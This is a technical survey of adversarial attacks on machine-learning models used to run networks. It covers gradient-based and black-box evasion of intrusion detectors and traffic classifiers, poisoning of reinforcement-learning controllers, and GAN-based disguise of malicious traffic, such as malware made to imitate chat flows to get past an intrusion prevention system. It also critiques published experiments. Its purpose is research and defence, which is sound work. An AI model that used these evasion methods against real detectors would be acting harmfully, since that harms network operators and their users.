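# Adversarial Attacks on AI That Manages Wireless and Wired Networks: Demonstrations and Threat Models

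## How machine learning is used to run networks, and how it can be attacked

Operators of mobile networks, company networks and internet backbones use machine-learning models to detect intrusions, distinguish video calls from file downloads, recognise radio signals and allocate capacity. An adversarial attack manipulates traffic, radio signals or training data to make one of these models give a wrong output. Anyone who sends packets or radio waves through a network supplies part of the model's input, so an attacker does not have to break into the computer that runs the model.

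Research on attacks of this kind predates deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 2000s, when researchers showed that slight edits to a spam message could get it past a linear filter. Most of the mathematics that network researchers now use comes from work on image recognition from 2013 onwards, and this borrowing causes much of the difficulty in judging attacks on networks.

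### The control loop

Telecommunication operators long ran their networks by hand, using support systems that reported faults and performance and let staff change the configuration. Kephart and Chess proposed an alternative called autonomic computing, in which systems configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) traces present-day network automation to that proposal. In *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves*, Feamster and Rexford (2017) set out a research plan for a "self-driving network". They complained that measurement and control ran separately, with a human operator in between.

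In a self-driving network, the operator states a goal, and software works out what to measure, what to infer from the measurements, what to decide and how to act. Feamster and Rexford give the example of slowing traffic to any destination that receives a certain type of DNS response from many distinct senders, a pattern typical of denial-of-service floods. (DNS translates internet names into addresses.) The network counts these responses per destination, infers from the counts which destinations are under attack, decides on a rate limit and installs it in the switches. When the network measures again, the new counts reflect that limit.

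Congestion control has the same structure, with explicit arithmetic. Let $v_{ij}$ be the volume of traffic that enters the network at point $i$ and leaves at point $j$, and let $r_{ij\ell}$ be the fraction of it that crosses link $\ell$. The load on the link is then

$$u_\ell=\sum_{i,j} r_{ij\ell}\,v_{ij}.$$

The operator wants to minimize $\sum_\ell f(u_\ell/c_\ell)$, where $c_\ell$ is the capacity of link $\ell$ and $f$ rises ever more steeply as a link fills up. The network measures the volumes $v_{ij}$ and solves for the routes $r_{ij\ell}$. Someone who can inflate the measured volume between two points could therefore shift the routes of other people's traffic without access to a router.

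*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) describes how operators moved from polling device counters at intervals to measuring individual flows and packets. These much finer measurements give models more data to work with, but they also give outsiders more inputs to influence.

### Where the models sit

Learned models can take over the inferring, the deciding, or both. Two of their most common jobs, intrusion detection and traffic classification, usually use flow records. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, explain how these records are made. A probe captures and timestamps packets, then groups those with the same source and destination addresses and ports and the same transport protocol. It updates each group's packet count, byte count and timings as packets arrive, and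 closes the record when the connection ends or has been idle for a set time, such as 30 seconds. The model receives these statistics, not the packets. The main reason for this approach is that encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size or timing.

An intrusion detector labels such a record "benign" or "malicious". A traffic classifier labels it by application, so that the operator can prioritise a video call over a download, plan capacity or bill by type of traffic. In radio networks, the input is the received signal. A spectrum-sensing model estimates whether a channel is free or who is using it, and related models recognise modulation, the scheme by which a signal carries bits.

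Resource allocation comes later in the loop, at the decision step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) surveys studies in which a neural network sets the transmit power of a base station with very many antennas. The model outputs a set of numbers, and an attack can change them to an allocation that the equipment cannot carry out. Fault-diagnosis models take alarms, logs and performance measurements and output a likely cause, which a technician or an automatic repair routine then acts on.

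Most of the detectors and classifiers are trained by supervised learning. Engineers collect labeled examples, such as flows known to be benign or malicious, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when the model's output for input $x$ disagrees with the true label $y$. Good labels are scarce in network security because attacks are rare and new ones keep appearing. Supervised learning also assumes that later inputs will resemble the training data and that nobody has tampered with them. *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (Usama, Qadir and colleagues, 2019) traces the models' vulnerability to this assumption.

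Reinforcement learning suits decisions for which no one can specify the right answer in advance. At each step, an agent observes the network's state, chooses an action, such as how much radio capacity to give each group of users, and receives a reward, a number that is high when the users get the service they were promised. Over many steps, training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions, to maximise the expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An attacker can falsify the observations to make the agent choose a bad action at that step, or falsify the rewards so that it learns a bad policy.

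### Kinds of attack and of attacker

Attacks can be grouped by the stage they target. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a model already in use. An altered input that causes a wrong output is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data or feedback the model learns from, so the effect can continue after the attacker has left.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output, while in an untargeted attack any wrong output will do. The difference matters for a classifier that sorts traffic into ten kinds, but *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that it disappears for a detector with only two outputs, because the only wrong answer for a malicious flow is "benign".

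A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and abilities. In a presentation, Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker knows something, perhaps the list of features but not the weights. Usama and colleagues count partial access as black-box too. They also separate black-box attackers who can query the model from those who cannot, which may be the more useful distinction on a network. A query there often means sending a packet and watching whether it arrives. The attacker then gets only hard-label feedback, meaning the model's decision without scores, and each failed attempt may be logged.

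### Computing an adversarial example

Let $x$ be the input, $f(x)$ the label that the model assigns and $\delta$ the attacker's change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the search for an adversarial example as a minimisation:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t,$$

where $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change. Their only other condition was that every pixel stay within its normal range. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine, and found changes too small to notice that turned photographs of various things into "ostrich" for the network under test.

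That search is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ tells, for each feature, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The method keeps only the sign and moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. For a targeted attack the step goes the other way, towards a low loss on the wanted label, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

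$$x' = x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation for why such a crude step works. In a linear model with $n$ features whose weights have average magnitude $m$, moving each feature by $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With hundreds or thousands of pixels, tiny shifts add up to a large one. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

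The one-step method aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest change, a point that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0=x.$$

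Clipping keeps every feature within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In tests on 50,000 photographs, the iterative methods fooled an image classifier more often than the single-step method did, and with finer changes, as long as $\varepsilon$ was moderate.

Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, generalises the clipping. After each step the method returns the input to the nearest point in a set $S$ of allowed changes around $x$:

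$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y)\big)\big).$$

If $S$ allows each feature to move by up to $\varepsilon$, this is the same operation as before. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from many random points near each image, up to 100,000 for some, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

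### Attacks without access to the model

All these formulas need the gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have, but such an attacker can exploit transferability instead. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another with a different design or different training data. Among six models for handwritten digits, though, examples made for one model caused error rates ranging from 2% to 87% in the others.

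An attacker can train a surrogate model, compute adversarial examples on it with white-box methods and send them to the real target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries were enough to train surrogates whose adversarial examples succeeded 96% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 89% of the time against one hosted by Google. The companion study *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, could serve as surrogates for every type of model it examined except decision trees. This exception matters here because network researchers have relied heavily on decision trees and on random forests, which combine many of them.

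A universal perturbation removes the need to compute a new change for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one vector $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_x\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The perturbation $v$ must stay within a size limit and change the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of all inputs, where $\delta$ is a tolerated failure rate. The algorithm goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current $v$ fails on one, it adds the smallest extra change that moves that image across the decision boundary, then shrinks the result to the permitted size. With pixel changes of at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the vectors fooled six image classifiers on 78% to 94% of photographs not used to compute them. This is useful for attacking a radio receiver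 because the perturbation is ready before the next signal arrives.

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. Engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the correct labels for them. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate of a digit classifier on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9% in this way. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general aim as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

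in which the inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. Their networks kept an accuracy of 89% on digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on small colour photographs. The protection extends no further than the set $S$. For images, a small box around each pixel value is a tolerable guess at what an attacker would do. What $S$ should be for network traffic is much less clear, and a small numerical case helps to see why.

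### A detector with three features

Take a linear detector with weights $w=(2,-1,3)$ and bias $-1.5$. It computes the score

$$s(x)=2x_1-x_2+3x_3-1.5$$

and reports a flow as malicious when the score is above zero. Suppose that $x_1$ is the number of packets, $x_2$ the duration and $x_3$ the number of bytes, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A flow with features $(0.5,\,0.4,\,0.5)$ scores $1.0-0.4+1.5-1.5=0.6$, so the detector flags it.

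The gradient of the score is $w$, and for a linear model the fast gradient sign method gives the most damaging change possible for a given $\varepsilon$. To lower the score, the attacker reduces each feature with a positive weight and raises the one with a negative weight. With $\varepsilon=0.15$, the features become $(0.35,\,0.55,\,0.35)$. The score falls by $0.15\times(2+1+3)=0.9$, to $-0.3$, so the detector classifies the flow as benign. Any $\varepsilon$ above 0.1 would have had the same result.

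An attacker smuggling out a stolen file could not make this change in full, because it requires sending fewer packets and fewer bytes, and the file has a fixed size. The attacker can do little except slow the transfer down. If only $x_2$ can change, the same shift of 0.15 lowers the score to 0.45, so the detector still flags the flow and the attack fails. A larger delay would not help, because $x_2$ would have to exceed 1.0, the top of its scale, before the score fell below zero.

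An attacker altering an image rarely has this problem, because each pixel can be changed independently and a photograph with slightly wrong pixels is still a photograph. Flow features depend on each other because the same packets produce them all. Adding dummy packets, for instance, raises both $x_1$ and $x_3$, and both increases move the score in the wrong direction for the attacker. The packets must also remain valid, with lengths, checksums and sequence numbers that the receiving computer accepts. Finally, the altered traffic must still achieve the attacker's goal, so a flood must remain fast enough to overwhelm the server.

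### From features back to packets

A feature-space attack edits the numbers in $x$ and stops there. A traffic-space attack alters the packets or signals and lets the feature extractor compute $x$ afresh. Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave the general theory of this gap. They call the world of real objects the problem space, and they worked mainly on Android malware, though the theory carries over to packets. Write $z$ for the real object, $\varphi$ for the feature extractor and $\mathbf{T}$ for the sequence of alterations. What the model receives is

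$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))=x+\delta^*+\eta,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the change that the attacker wanted and $\eta$ collects the side-effect features, the unplanned changes that come with keeping the object valid. In the example above, suppose that slowing the transfer makes the sender repeat some packets, which adds 0.03 to the packet count and 0.02 to the bytes. The score then ends at 0.57 instead of 0.45. Side effects can also help the attacker, but in general nobody can calculate them in advance.

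Pierazzi and colleagues require a real attack to respect four kinds of constraint:

- Available transformations are the alterations that the attacker can make at all. Someone who controls an infected computer can delay or pad its packets but cannot rewrite the server's replies.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what it did before, which the attacker has to confirm by tests. A port scan must still find the open ports.
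- Plausibility means that the object would look genuine to a person who inspected it, such as an analyst reading traffic logs.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the alteration survives any routine clean-up ahead of the model. If a firewall strips odd header options, an attack that depends on them fails.

They also proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding feature constraints. The converse also requires the attacker to know valid alterations that can produce any permitted change in the features, which is a strong condition. Images nearly meet this condition but network flows do not, though an attacker may find a subset of features that can be set freely and search only among those. Finding a feature-space attack is therefore a reason to look for a problem-space attack, while a thorough search that finds no feature-space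 attack rules out a problem-space one.

Real attacks are still possible under these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues disguised Android malware by adding working pieces of code from harmless apps, without removing anything from the malware. This took a few minutes per app on average. A recent attack on detectors for industrial networks changes packet timing. These detectors divide traffic into time windows and compute features for each window, so moving a packet across a boundary changes the features of two windows without changing the packet's contents. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) shifted the packets of attack flows just enough to cross the nearest boundary, staying within each flow's normal variation in timing and without querying the detector. On two industrial datasets, detection got worse for flows with many packets and hardly changed for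 other kinds of attack. A rival method that queried the detector succeeded more often but needed many queries for every window.

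## The first attacks on models for self-driving networks, 2018–2019

The year after Feamster and Rexford set out their plan for a self-driving network, Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Cognitive Self-Organizing Networks*, made what they believed was the first attempt to attack the models such a network would rely on. The field had not settled on a standard learned component that they could attack, so they built their own malware classifier and used it as a proxy for everything the network would have to manage: faults, configuration, accounting, performance and security.

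### Malware drawn as images

The classifier identifies a program's malware family from a greyscale image of its file. Each byte, a number from 0 to 255, sets the brightness of one pixel, and the pixels are laid out in rows. Programs from the same family tend to produce images with similar textures. The dataset held 9,458 such images from 25 families of worms, trojans, backdoors and other malware. Usama and colleagues shrank every image to 28 by 28 pixels, trained a convolutional neural network (the usual kind of network for images) on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. It classified 98.39% of the test images correctly.

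They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model but no power to change it or its training data. The fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon=0.1$ cut accuracy to 1.87%. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual with this method, each pixel moved by about 25 of the 256 shades of grey. Random guessing among 25 families would score about 4%, so the attack did more than make the images hard to recognize. The iterative version cut accuracy to 0.90%.

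Adversarial training restored much of the accuracy lost to the one-step attack, but far less of that lost to the iterative one. The table gives percentage accuracy on the altered images by number of passes through the training data and size of change.

| Training passes | $\varepsilon$ | One-step attack | One-step, after adversarial training | Iterative attack | Iterative, after adversarial training |
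|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.87 | 78.16 | 0.90 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 88.17 | 0.75 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 91.70 | 0.91 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 94.91 | 0.48 | 72 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 98.07 | 0.27 | 38 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 97.75 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 96.73 | 0.70 | 77 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 96.60 | 0.64 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 97.43 | 1.02 | 31 |

Against the one-step attack, larger changes did not make recovery harder, and after ten passes they made it easier, possibly because a single large step leaves a regular pattern that a network can learn to recognise. Against the iterative attack, recovery fell steeply as $\varepsilon$ grew, and more training helped only when the changes were fairly small.

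Usama and colleagues concluded that adversarial training protects only against the kind of example used in the training. They describe the model that failed on iterative examples as the same one that had learned to resist one-step examples, but the accuracies on unaltered images differ between the two sets of runs, which suggests separate models. If the second set trained on iterative examples, the defence failed even against the attack that the training covered. They also do not report whether they recomputed the examples after retraining, as an attacker with full knowledge would. If they did not, the recovered accuracies overstate how well the defence works. The experiment also could not reveal a drawback found in *PANTS* (2024), a later study of traffic classifiers, where training on altered samples that no real traffic could produce lowered accuracy without much gain in robustness.

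It is doubtful that the altered images correspond to working programs. Usama and colleagues state that they kept the malware executable by changing only zero padding and uninitialised data, which do not affect what the program does. But their third attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, altered 76% to 96% of the 784 pixels on average and left accuracy between 5% and 20%. The attack normally needs to change only a few features because it starts with those that most influence the output; in the work that introduced it, about 4% were enough. Padding and unused data would have to fill most of a typical file to contain as many changes as were made here.

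Shrinking the images also means that each pixel summarises many bytes of the file, so an altered small image does not determine which bytes to change. Usama and colleagues do not report rebuilding a file and running it, so this is a feature-space attack.

An attacker would also gain little from this attack. All 25 classes are malware, so the model cannot label a file benign. Usama and colleagues write that the probability of evading the classifier rose from 1% to 97%, but evasion here means that the file is assigned to the wrong malware family, and a network that blocks all malware would still block it.

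Later research showed that attacks on image-based malware classifiers can produce working files. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) describes one called COPYCAT, which adds data to the end of a program or embeds a program from another class in it. It caused misclassification rates of 98.9% for Windows malware and 96.5% for malware aimed at connected devices, and every altered file could still run.

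### Moving a record towards the other class

A year later Usama and colleagues, now joined by Mounir Hamdi, switched from images to traffic records. They trained two kinds of model, a deep neural network and a support vector machine, to distinguish denial-of-service traffic from normal traffic, and did the same for sorting flows into ten kinds of application. A support vector machine is an older type of classifier that places the boundary between classes to leave the widest possible gap. Their version allows the boundary to curve.

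The attack begins by finding the features that best separate two classes. For this it uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a feature $X$ and a class label $C$,

$$I(X;C)=H(C)-H(C\mid X),$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(C\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose that half of all records are attacks, so that $H(C)=1$. A feature with the same spread of values in both classes has a mutual information of 0, and one that separates them perfectly has 1. A feature that is high in 90% of attacks and in 10% of normal records comes out at about 0.53.

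Engineers use the same quantity to build classifiers. Moore and Zuev (2005), in *Internet Traffic Classification Using Bayesian Analysis Techniques*, filtered their features with a measure based on it and raised the accuracy of a simple traffic classifier from 65% to 94%. An attacker can use such a ranking of features to decide which ones to alter.

The next step moves the chosen features of an attack record closer to those of normal traffic. Usama and colleagues describe it in words as a constrained minimisation of the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences. One way to write it is

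$$\min_\delta \sum_{j\in S}|x_j+\delta_j-n_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_j|\le 0.01,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen features, $x_j$ the value in the attack record and $n_j$ the value in normal traffic. All other features stay as they are. The solution is simple: each chosen feature moves straight towards its normal value until it gets there or has used up its allowance. A feature at 0.30 with a normal value of 0.20 ends at 0.29.

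Usama and colleagues assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the classifier, but neither step of the attack, as they describe it, needs the model's gradient or parameters. The attacker instead needs labelled traffic from both classes, so the attack is more realistic than its threat model in this respect.

### The intrusion test

For the first task, they used the normal and denial-of-service records from NSL-KDD, a standard labelled intrusion dataset, and prepared 118 features. They changed two of these features by less than 0.01 each in 7,460 attack records. Accuracy on the attack class fell below 1% for the support vector machine and dropped by 70.7% for the neural network.

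Those 7,460 records made up 43.44% of the test data. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) lists 9,711 normal records and 7,458 denial-of-service records in the dataset's test file, so the attack covered nearly all the denial-of-service records, and the reported accuracies apply to that class as a whole.

A change of 0.01 may not be small. Usama and colleagues set this limit so that the altered traffic would still work as a denial-of-service attack, but they do not name the two features or explain how they scaled them. If a feature is a byte count of up to a billion, scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 means ten million bytes. If it is a yes-or-no flag, no real traffic corresponds to a change of 0.01. The researchers did not send any altered traffic to check that the attack still worked.

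### The traffic test and its denominators

The second task used 377,526 flows in ten classes, including web, mail, peer-to-peer, games and attack traffic. Usama and colleagues trained the classifiers on 80% of the flows and altered records of the MAIL class so that the classifiers would assign them to any other class. They report that accuracy on MAIL fell from 85% to nearly 24% for the support vector machine and from 96% to 11% for the neural network.

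These figures cannot describe the whole MAIL class. The test set contained 5,700 MAIL flows, of which 700 were altered. The neural network had classified 96% of the class correctly, or 5,472 flows. If all 700 altered flows had been among these and had fooled the network, it would still have classified 4,772 flows correctly, or 84%. The same calculation for the support vector machine gives 73%. To reach 11%, the network would have to make 4,845 new mistakes, almost seven times the number of altered flows.

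The 24% and 11% are most likely accuracies on the altered flows alone. If so, the classifiers still recognised about 168 and 77 of the 700 altered flows, and the attack was strong. But the "after" figures would then cover only the altered flows, while the "before" figure covers the whole class. An operator would find about one mail flow in eight misclassified and the rest unaffected. The number of altered flows could also be a misprint.

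In their original description of the data, Moore and Zuev count 328,091 web flows. A program that always answered "web" would be right for 87% of all flows, so the support vector machine's overall accuracy of 89% is only slightly better. Usama and colleagues also say that the attack works equally well for any other class, but they give no figures. The games class has only eight flows in the whole dataset, so a fifth of the data would contain one or two.

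*Discriminators for use in flow-based classification* (Moore, Zuev and Crogan, 2005) reports that the flows were recorded on 20 August 2003 at a research site with about 1,000 users. The recordings were almost 16 years old when they were used to represent the traffic of future networks. The paper's list of 248 features also shows that the attack would be hard to carry out with real packets. The list includes the minimum, quartiles, median, mean, maximum and variance of the same packet sizes, which a sender cannot set independently, and many features of the server's own packets. The first feature is the server's port number, and a client that changed it would usually fail to reach the mail server.

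### From a wrong label to a wrong decision

Both experiments attack models that would be used in the measurement stage of a self-driving network or feed into it. The 2018 paper warns of cascading damage to the whole network, but its experiment could not show this because no other component received the classifier's output.

Usama and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the 2019 work. They call their two tasks surrogates, restrict the study to telemetry (the network's measurement of itself), and leave attacks on the other components, most of which would use reinforcement learning, for later. They defend this focus by noting that the rest of the network relies on telemetry, so a fault there makes the whole network less efficient.

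That is a reasonable argument for studying telemetry first, but it doesn't establish how much harm a wrong label does. Suppose the detector labels a flood as normal traffic. The links still fill up, and a routing program that works from measured volumes would still try to move other traffic out of the way, but a controller that relied on the label might give the flood more capacity. The outcome depends on what else the controller measures and how soon it measures again, and testing this requires a classifier connected to a controller. A misclassified mail flow would probably matter less, since the worst likely result is that some email gets the wrong priority.

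The 2018 attack used white-box knowledge of the model, which a real attacker might not have. The 2019 attack did not use this knowledge, but both experiments let the attacker write directly into the model's input.

### Metrics for models that run networks

Usama and colleagues also argued that accuracy is the wrong measure for such models. It describes average performance, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. They proposed three additional metrics.

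Inference stability compares the distribution of the model's outputs before and after an attack. They suggest "divergence to the average", better known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of traffic that receive label $i$ before and after, and $M_i$ is the average of the two, it is

$$D(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

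The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. Because it is calculated over all traffic together, it misses changes that cancel out. If an attack makes the model label 100 mail flows as web and 100 web flows as mail, each label's share stays the same and the divergence remains 0. Comparing outputs flow by flow would detect these changes.

Classification accuracy variance measures the change in accuracy from before an attack to after it, to show damage and recovery. The misclassification ratio is the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. Reporting it separately would have settled the doubt about the MAIL figures, because its denominator is the number of altered flows. All three metrics measure only the model's output, but an operator would also want to know about delayed calls, lost packets and customers blocked by mistake.

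The accompanying guidelines for testing defences, which draw on work by Carlini and others on image classifiers, remain more useful than the metrics. Under them, a tester should state what the attacker knows, assume the attacker adapts to the defence, use strong optimisation-based attacks, and check whether adversarial examples made for other models still succeed against the defended one. The 2018 recovery figures are incomplete by these rules because they do not show how the retrained classifier would perform against an attacker who adapts.

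### The black-box follow-up

In June 2019, Usama, Qayyum and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge in *Black-box adversarial machine learning attack on network traffic classification*. According to Li, the attacker knows neither the model's training data nor its architecture, and again uses mutual information to choose which features to alter. The data are divided into ordinary traffic and traffic sent through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom.

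When the models only had to separate Tor from other traffic, the neural network's accuracy fell from 96% to 77% and the support vector machine's from 93.54% to 77.41%. In a test with several classes, where the attack targeted chat traffic, the neural network fell from 96.3% to 2% and the support vector machine from 96.4% to 63.95%. The support vector machine had done far worse than the neural network in the intrusion test, so neither type is safer in general. The follow-up confirmed that the attack works without access to the model, but it still targeted a traffic classifier whose output no controller used.

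The group soon extended the work to mobile networks. Farooq, Usama and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial ML Attack on Self Organizing Cellular Networks*, attacked a model for one task in a self-organizing mobile network and used an explanation technique to examine its errors. Usama, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens*, attacked something closer to a system that acts on what it observes, a simulated radio link whose transmitter learns by reinforcement how to encode messages, using feedback from the receiver. Over 600 rounds, they added 200 perturbations, computed on a different model, between rounds 200 and 400. The receiver's accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80% and recovered after the attack ended, an effect that a fixed test set cannot show. The transmitter's decisions affected only its own link, and it did not route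 traffic or allocate capacity.

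## IDSGAN: disguising attack records with a generative adversarial network

Usama and colleagues ranked the features of a traffic record and moved the most informative ones towards their normal values. An attacker can also have a neural network make all the changes, training it on many attack records until a detector classifies its output as normal. *IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), and researchers still build on its design.

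### Two networks in competition

A GAN consists of two neural networks with opposed aims. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into artificial data. The discriminator $D$ receives a mixture of real and artificial examples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Their usual losses are

$$J_D=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big],\qquad J_G=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log D(G(z))\big].$$

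The two networks train in turn. The discriminator gets better at spotting artificial data, and the generator uses the discriminator's gradient to make its output look more real.

A GAN in this form is hard to train. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) attributed much of the difficulty to how the GAN compares real and artificial data. A well-trained discriminator in effect measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Usama and colleagues proposed as a stability metric. Suppose the real data lie along a vertical line and the artificial data along a parallel line at distance $\theta$. The lines share no points, so the divergence is at its maximum whether $\theta$ is 10 or 0.001, and the generator gets no indication that moving its data closer to the real data would help.

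Arjovsky and colleagues used the earth-mover or Wasserstein distance instead. This is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work means the amount moved times the distance. In the example it equals $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other. The distance can be written as

$$W=\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{artificial}}[f(x)],$$

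where $f$ may be any function whose value never changes faster than the distance between its inputs. A neural network called the critic takes the role of $f$ and outputs a score instead of a probability. To keep it from becoming too steep, Arjovsky and colleagues cut its weights back to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update, a method they themselves called "clearly terrible". *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced it with a penalty that grows as the length of the critic's gradient departs from 1.

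### Malware that imitated a chat program

Earlier in 2018, Rigaki and Garcia's *Bringing a GAN to a Knife-Fight* had used a GAN to make real malware communicate like a legitimate application. The malware was Flu, an open-source program for remotely controlling an infected computer. Flu pauses three seconds between the steps of its exchange with its server, which gives its traffic a regular rhythm that is easy to spot.

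Rigaki and Garcia trained the GAN on 217 flows of Facebook chat. They then changed the Flu malware so that the generator set the size and duration of each flow and the wait before the next one. A router between the malware and its server ran an intrusion prevention system that modeled the size, duration and regularity of flows and blocked everything that did not resemble Facebook chat.

After 50 passes of GAN training, the router blocked the malware in 44% of the five-minute periods. This fell to 3% after 200 passes and to zero after 400, while the malware kept receiving commands. However, in about 37% of the periods there were too few flows for the router to make a decision. The disguise also slowed the malware from 75–100 flows per period to an average of just over five. The same day of recorded chat supplied both the GAN's training data and the router's profile of permitted traffic, an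 advantage that a real attacker might not have.

### How IDSGAN trains its generator

Unlike this experiment, which altered real traffic, IDSGAN alters rows in a dataset. Its generator, a five-layer neural network, receives a malicious record $M$, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, and a noise vector $N$ of nine random numbers. It turns these into a new record of the same length as $M$. The program then sets values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, rounds yes-or-no features to 0 or 1, and keeps the original values of features that must not change.

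Next, the target IDS labels a batch of altered records and genuine normal ones. These labels are all that the attacker learns from the target, so this is hard-label feedback. The generator needs a gradient, which labels do not provide, so the discriminator learns to imitate the target and supplies one. It serves as a surrogate model, with the loss

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}_{s\in B_{\text{normal}}}D(s)-\mathbb{E}_{s\in B_{\text{attack}}}D(s),$$

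where $B_{\text{normal}}$ and $B_{\text{attack}}$ are the records that the target labelled normal and malicious. Minimising this loss gives low scores to accepted records and high scores to flagged ones. The generator minimises

$$L_G=\mathbb{E}_{M,N}\,D(G(M,N)),$$

the average score of its altered records. Suppose that accepted records score 0.2 on average and flagged ones 0.9. If an altered record scores 0.9, the discriminator's gradient shows which changes to its features would bring the score down towards 0.2.

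IDSGAN's discriminator separates records that the intrusion detection system accepts from those it flags, whereas an ordinary GAN's discriminator separates real data from generated data. So neither the generator's loss nor the discriminator's rewards a record for resembling traffic that could actually occur or for staying close to the original.

Training also requires many labels, because the altered records change each round and the target has to label them again. Lin and colleagues trained for 100 passes on tens of thousands of records, which could require more than a million queries. Sending that many is easy when the detector runs on one's own computer, but on a live network each query would be an attempted attack.

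### The 41 features and the ones that stay fixed

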